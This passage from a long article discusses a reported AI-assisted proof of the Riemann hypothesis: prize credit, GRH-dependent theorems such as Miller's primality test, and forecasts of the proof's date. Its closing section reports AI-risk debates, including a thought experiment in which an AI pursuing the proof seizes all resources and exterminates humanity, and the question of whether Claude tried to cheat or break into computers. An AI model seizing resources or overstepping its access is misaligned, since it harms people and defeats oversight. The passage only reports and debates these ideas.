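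Credit could cause more trouble. Under the rules, the institute may pay one person, divide the money among several or pay nobody, for example if it can't settle who deserves the credit. theHigherGeometer remarked in September that the institute cannot give the prize to an AI. Alpöge appears to be eligible, since the rules don't limit how much help a solver may receive. But the institute also gives special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and it may include their author in the award. For Navier–Stokes, theHigherGeometer imagined the money going to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose research program had led to the solution. For RH, one such insight came from a paper that OpenAI's model wrote and the company signed, so there may be no person to include.

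### Theorems that no longer need an "if"

Mathematicians can use the result without waiting for the institute or for an explanation. Many theorems in number theory begin "If GRH is true", and knowing that it is true is enough to remove that condition. For example, Schoenfeld's bound on the error in counting primes now holds unconditionally for every x from 2,657 upward.

Another example is a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976. To test an odd number n, one divides n − 1 by 2 until an odd number d remains. One then chooses a whole number a, not a multiple of n, and finds the remainder of aᵈ on division by n. If the remainder is 1 or n − 1, n passes. Otherwise one keeps squaring the remainder and reducing the result modulo n, up to the exponent (n − 1)/2, and n passes if n − 1 appears and fails otherwise. A prime passes for every a, so a number that fails for any a is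 not prime.

Some composite numbers pass for some choices of a. For example, 2,047 is 23 × 89, but it passes for a = 2 because d is 1,023 and 2¹⁰²³ leaves remainder 1. It fails for a = 3 because 3¹⁰²³ leaves remainder 1,565.

The difficulty is knowing when to stop. Eric Bach proved that if GRH holds, every odd composite number fails for some a below

2 × (log n)²

For 2,047 this limit is about 116. For a 300-digit number it is at most about 954,000, which a computer can manage, while looking for divisors one by one could take some 10¹⁵⁰ steps. A number that passes for every a up to the limit is now certain to be prime. RH alone would not have been enough, because Bach's argument uses Dirichlet L-functions.

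This changes little in practice. Most software tries random values of a, each of which has at least a 3/4 chance of showing that a composite number is composite, so the chance of missing one after 50 tries is below one in 10³⁰. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a reasonably fast test that is always right and does not depend on GRH, though Miller's test is faster in theory.

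If GRH is true, a list that Leonhard Euler made in the eighteenth century is also complete. It contains 65 positive whole numbers that cannot be written as ab + bc + ca, where a, b and c are different positive whole numbers. The largest is 1,848. The number 10 is on the list, but 11 is not, because it equals 1 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 1. In 1973 Peter Weinberger showed that at most two numbers are missing from the list, and none if GRH is true.

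Other theorems remain conditional because the release does not prove everything they assume. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats every six digits, the longest possible period for a division by 7. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved that 1/p has the longest possible period, p − 1, for infinitely many primes p, provided that a version of RH holds for the zeta functions of certain larger number systems. Most of these number systems are neither totally real nor CM fields, so even the extensions of 29 November do not cover them.

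## Arguments and forecasts about the date

Forecasters were much better at predicting who would prove the Riemann hypothesis than when it would be proved. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls being asked at a seminar in Sweden in September 2025 whether a human or AI would prove it. He chose AI. People had struggled with the problem for so long, he said, that AI would probably be involved if anything happened soon, but he did not say that anything would.

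### The case for the machine

A fuller argument for betting on the machine has four premises:

1. RH has a proof short enough for someone to find.
2. A formal statement of RH makes it cheap to check attempts.
3. Machines were getting better at mathematics faster than people were making progress on RH.
4. The ideas that a proof needs lay within reach of existing mathematics.

Before November 2026, nobody could know whether RH had a proof short enough to find. The twelve trillion zeros known to lie on the critical line were evidence that RH is true, but a true statement may have no proof, or only proofs too long to find. In a 2024 interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Vlad Tenev, who founded Harmonic with Tudor Achim, said he thought an AI system should be able either to prove RH or to show that it is undecidable. The best evidence against a short proof was how little progress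 people had made. In Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, published in May 2026, the number theorist Andrew Granville says that the few good ideas over the years "all ran out of steam early". Liu's version is now about 700 pages long, but people have written longer proofs of other theorems.

Harmonic's founders built their company on the idea that a program can improve quickly if Lean checks its proofs, because no human has to mark its work. Achim added that a program that teaches itself a board game eventually reaches the best possible strategy, while mathematics has no such limit. An undated essay, *A prediction on AI and mathematics*, makes a similar argument based on "almost unlimited self-play" and predicts superhuman AI mathematicians within ten years.

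Achim also gave the best objection. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it can't show whether a program is getting closer to one. *The Mathematician at the Wall*, an essay written before the proof, contrasts this with mountaineering, where a climber can see the summit. Someone working on a conjecture can't tell whether the proof is one idea or a century away. Both the premise and the objection are right. Lean confirmed within a day that the proof was correct, but it is unclear how much it helped Claude and Alpöge find the argument.

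Human mathematicians were making hardly any progress toward a proof. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told Scientific American that "nothing is happening, and I don't really expect anything to happen". Two years earlier, James Maynard and Larry Guth had made the biggest advance in decades, slightly tightening a limit on zeros far from the critical line. Maynard considered it a workaround and had no good idea how to start on RH.

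Some doubted that machines that did well in contests could do research at all. In July 2025, when AI models had just reached gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI proof of RH was now clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not." Litt (2025) noted that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed likely obstacles: long context (how much material a model must keep track of), long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data.

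Developers have worked around some of these obstacles without removing them. No model needs to keep 17 million lines in context if many agents can each prove one lemma and store the result, and Lean rejects pieces that don't fit together. Google DeepMind had already shown how to produce training data in bulk by translating problems into Lean. It is still unclear how to reward anything short of a finished proof, and Alpöge did some of the long-term planning for RH himself. Litt was writing about autonomous research, and the proof of RH was not autonomous, so his list of obstacles has proved more accurate than his "Obviously not". He also acknowledged that some or all of the obstacles might soon be overcome. By August 2026 he had conceded a bet, made the year before, that AI could not write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math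 skills*.

Maynard took the lack of any clear route to a proof as a hint that one would require a great deal of new mathematics. By contrast, Tenev argued in 2024 that Terence Tao's great strength was absorbing many papers and finding connections between them, and that AI models are good at this.

Mathematicians had long expected a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to need new concepts. OpenAI's October proof was the first real test of that expectation, and it only connected existing concepts. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology described it to Quanta Magazine as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis also uses familiar ideas (theta lifts, Selmer groups and Landau's theorem), although nobody had used such a long chain of lifts before.

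These premises explain why the winner was easier to predict than the date. If RH had no short proof, or needed mathematics that nobody had, people would have been as stuck as the machines. Whether a human or a machine would prove it first therefore depended mainly on how easily proofs could be checked and which side was improving faster, and by 2025 there was good evidence about both. The date also depended on how close the missing ideas were, and there was almost no evidence about that until October 2026.

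### The forecasts

The best early forecast came from Tenev and Achim, who had a product to sell. Their 2024 web note is titled *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028* and continues "and solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2029". Their date for the Riemann hypothesis was three years too late, and most other forecasts were much further off.

Several of these forecasts come from Metaculus. One is from a question by clearthis and Caracoa, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*. Others appear in the list of related questions on isinlor's page, and *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) gives the last one before the release. Manifold had a similar market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* Williams adds an estimate from superforecasters, people with unusually good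 forecasting records.

| Date made | Source | Question | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Harmonic's founders | When will AI and people together prove RH? | By 2029 |
| November 2024 | Metaculus, clearthis and Caracoa | Will an AI system solve a Millennium Prize problem before July 2025? | 1% |
| July 2025 | Manifold | In what year will AI solve a Millennium Prize problem? | 55% for 2025–2029 |
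| November 2025 | Metaculus, listed by isinlor | When will RH be solved? | Median December 2059 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus, listed by isinlor | When will an AI system, operating independently, settle a Millennium Prize problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal? | Median June 2035 |
| December 2025 | Manifold | Will an AI model write out a proof of RH by the end of 2025? | 1% |
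| December 2025 | Manifold | Will AI solve one of 129 major conjectures before 2027? | 13% |
| Between October 2025 and February 2026 | Manifold | Will a human or an AI model solve RH by 2028? | Human 2–3%, AI 3%, both together 8–20%, no proof 75–86% |
| April 2026 | Manifold | Will OpenAI find the first proof of RH before 2027? | 3% |
| July 2026 | Metaculus, reported by Mowshowitz | When will RH be resolved? | 2040s |
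| 10 August 2026 | Anthropic | Will the techniques behind Claude's new theorem lead to a proof of RH? | Not expected |
| About October 2026 | Terence Tao | When might an AI-assisted proof of RH come? | 2050 |
| 2026 | Superforecasters, reported by Williams | Will anyone solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year? | 10% |
| Days before the release | Metaculus, reported by Häggström | When will RH be resolved? | 2035 |
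| November 2026 | A Claude model, reported by Mowshowitz | Will someone prove RH within a 40-day window? | 0.05% |

Metaculus's 2059 date for RH comes from a separate question with only 21 forecasters, so its three dates are not one steadily falling estimate. Medians also hide a wide spread. A copy of Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) shows a median of August 2035, with a 26.8 percent chance of success before 2030 and 6.7 percent after 2070. One early success can't show that forecasters who spread their estimates this widely were wrong.

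The November 2025 medians do reflect a mistaken view of how progress would go. They put an AI solution of some Millennium problem in 2035 and the proof of RH 24 years later. Different people may have answered the two questions, and the first question has strict conditions, but the forecasters evidently did not expect famous problems to be solved in quick succession. In fact, OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about ten weeks before Alpöge's release.

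Claude's forecast was far more pessimistic than the Metaculus crowd's. If the chance of a proof were the same every day, the crowd's median of nine years away would mean a chance of about 0.8 percent in any 40 days, while Claude's estimate of 0.05 percent would mean a median about 150 years away. Claude also called anything above 0.5 percent "badly miscalibrated" for such a short period, which would include the Metaculus forecast. The user apparently asked just after Alpöge's announcement, and Claude later recognized that its biggest error was failing to treat the question as a sign that something had happened.

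Manifold traders did well at predicting who would find a proof. In one copy of the market page, they gave a 14 percent chance of a proof by 2028, including 11 percentage points for a proof by AI, alone or with people. The figures were different in another copy from around the same time, but in both, traders rated collaboration between people and AI as the most likely way to get a proof.

### Why the forecasts were late

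Some of the forecasts were out of date. Many people on Metaculus enter a forecast and don't return to update it, so Mowshowitz assumes that the real expectation in November was somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. A clearer example is Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which showed 58 percent in January 2025. About two months earlier, the median on another Metaculus question about the same event was October 2031. The two forecasts can't both be right, because a 58 percent chance before 2028 puts the median before 2028. The first question had already closed, so nobody could correct its forecast.

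Other forecasters relied on history. In a comment on Manifold's *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved before 2030?*, a trader counted 500 years of work on the seven problems combined and one solution, Perelman's. That is a rate of one in 500 per problem per year. With six problems and seven years to go, the chance of any solution was

6 × 7 / 500

or about 8 percent. This is a reasonable starting point if the future resembles the past, but it assumes that nothing will change how fast people or machines solve problems. Another trader wrote that only an extreme believer in AI doom or a madman would bet on a solution. A third thought that Navier–Stokes might fall within the decade, which turned out to be right.

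The proof of RH also came with little warning. When Claude raised the proven share of zeros on the critical line in August, Scientific American wrote that the problem was no closer to a solution than a week before. Anthropic agreed that Claude's techniques were unlikely to lead to a proof, but added that Claude, "like many of us", might underestimate the rate of AI progress. Anthropic doubted only those techniques, and the November proof used different ones, so it would be unfair to count its statement as a failed forecast about RH.

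Progress was visible from 6 October. The number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman called OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far. Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that, in a sense, most consequences of RH already follow from the weaker result. Forecasters should then have moved their predicted date earlier, but it was hard to say how far. One natural measure of progress is the upper bound on the real parts of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros. For 167 years nobody had ruled out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. OpenAI's proof lowered the bound to some way below 1. Alpöge and Claude lowered it to 1/2 six weeks later, although anyone extrapolating from the first 167 years would have expected that step to take centuries.

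Both optimists and skeptics misread contest scores. Anyone who inferred from Olympiad gold medals that RH would soon be proved made a good forecast for a bad reason, since the contests don't test the ability to build theory. Skeptics wrongly assumed that the large gap between contests and research would take a long time to close. Häggström recalls that in September 2024 Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve RH. Litt was right that an hour and a half of contest work is very different from months of research, but AI systems progressed from one to the other in little more than a year.

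### Formal verification as a clue to timing

Formal verification was one of the easiest trends to measure, because anyone could see how much faster teams were formalizing known theorems. Such a trend is evidence about the date only to the extent that it would have looked different if a proof of RH had been decades away.

It was informative about the delay between finding a proof and confirming that it is correct, which was 16 years for the Kepler conjecture and a day for RH. Someone forecasting in 2024 might reasonably have allowed several years for referees to check a very long proof, but by the autumn of 2026 forecasters should have allowed almost no time for checking a proof released in Lean.

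It also suggested the earliest that a proof of this kind could have been useful. If a model had found the same argument in 2023, the model would have had to write it in prose, which would have been far too long for anyone to check. Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem showed that AI could now write out an argument of that size in Lean, which made a long, ugly proof of RH possible, though not necessarily likely.

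But the fact that Claude's agents formalized Fermat's theorem in 11 days was little evidence of whether the key idea for RH was six weeks or sixty years away. People can count the lemmas left in a formalization project because somebody has already written down the argument, but nobody had such a list for RH. The Lean check of the zeros up to height 10⁸, a week before the release, was even weaker evidence, because it would have been just as feasible if RH had no proof.

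Formal verification may also have brought the discovery of a proof closer by giving models a reliable reward to train on, as Harmonic's founders argue. Forecasters who accepted this argument had a reason to expect faster progress, but they couldn't work out a date from it because nobody knew how good a model had to be to find a proof.

### The odds on P versus NP

Forecasters had been much too slow on RH, but they moved quickly on another Millennium problem, P versus NP (whether problems with easily checked solutions are also easy to solve). Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who noticed that real-money markets now put the chance of someone resolving it before 2028 above 50 percent. The figure had been 5 percent a week earlier.

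Mowshowitz considers this an overreaction, although he thinks 5 percent was too low. Traders also put the chance of a verified solution by the end of 2026, then 37 days away, at 16 percent, which he considers too high. He thinks the prices for several later deadlines were too low and made no sense. The inconsistency suggests that traders were reacting to the news without working out what it implied for each date.

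In the same week as the RH news, on 23 November, Anthropic released a proof solving a problem that computer scientists had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, according to Herbst's *167 Years, Then a Week* (2026). That result bears more directly on P versus NP than a theorem about primes does. The proof of RH shows that AI can help with a famous problem when there is a solved counterpart to imitate, as Stepanov's theorem was for Alpöge and Claude. Whether the warm-up problem can serve as such a counterpart for P versus NP is a technical question that can't be settled by looking at the market price.

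### A warning sign named in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that RH had for three decades been the canary for dangerously advanced AI, an early warning like the birds that gas overcame before it harmed miners. This combines a historical claim, that people named RH as the warning in advance, with a prediction, that danger is near once AI solves it.

In October 2024, at a workshop at Harvard, Andrew Sutherland told a journalist from Scientific American that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis (RH) was "not one I'd want to meet", and that if it happened, mathematicians' jobs would be the least of anyone's problems. Two years later he was using Claude to help check the proof. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) links to a December 2024 post in which Yudkowsky also named RH as a dangerous threshold.

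The evidence for three decades is weaker. RH has a long history in writing about AI risk, but mostly as an example of a goal that could absorb unlimited computing power. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes an AI that is asked to prove RH and converts the whole solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. The idea may go back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and Nick Bostrom used it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The danger in this story comes from how the machine pursues its goal, so a successful proof would not be a warning of anything.

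RH was not the only candidate either. Häggström planned to cite a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander as an early example of RH in this role, but found he had misremembered it and Alexander had written about P versus NP. Other people may also misremember what they named in advance.

Yudkowsky expects the training methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. He compares the proof to a company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. The uranium is not yet weapons-grade, but the same process could enrich it further. He adds that AI's earlier successes might have come from choosing problems that happened to suit it, but that this can't explain the proof of RH because people had picked that problem beforehand.

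That last point is strong, since nobody could have chosen RH after seeing a machine solve it. It is less decisive than it sounds, because companies had also tried other famous problems without success, and Alpöge's attempt began to progress quickly when one of OpenAI's papers provided a way forward. Williams also objects that the ability to prove RH may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest problems there but still struggle to plan a wedding. This would be somewhat reassuring about AI in general but much less so about Yudkowsky's particular worry, since AI research is largely mathematics and programming. Williams grants that the proof may foreshadow faster progress in AI.

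Another reply is that RH was just easier than people thought. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares accepts this but doesn't find it reassuring, because finding much more efficient ways to build AI could also turn out to be easier than expected. This is a fair warning against confidence, but it gives no reason to think that finding them is in fact easy.

Snider agrees that powerful AI is coming soon but thinks the proof is good news for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He argues that AI became superhuman at research before it could act widely in the real world, and that Claude worked for weeks without trying to cheat or break into other people's computers, so AI might be able to help solve alignment while it is still safe to use. Snider calls it a coincidence that research ability came first, but *A prediction on AI and mathematics* had predicted that AI would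 master pure mathematics first because the subject is so well suited to self-play. His evidence that Claude behaved well is mostly that no incident made the news, and Anthropic has not published the autumn's conversations.

A commenter on Snider's post points out that his conclusion also depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is about as hard as RH, a machine that can prove RH is excellent news. If it is much harder, or has no lasting solution, the same machine could speed up AI research for years without making AI any safer.
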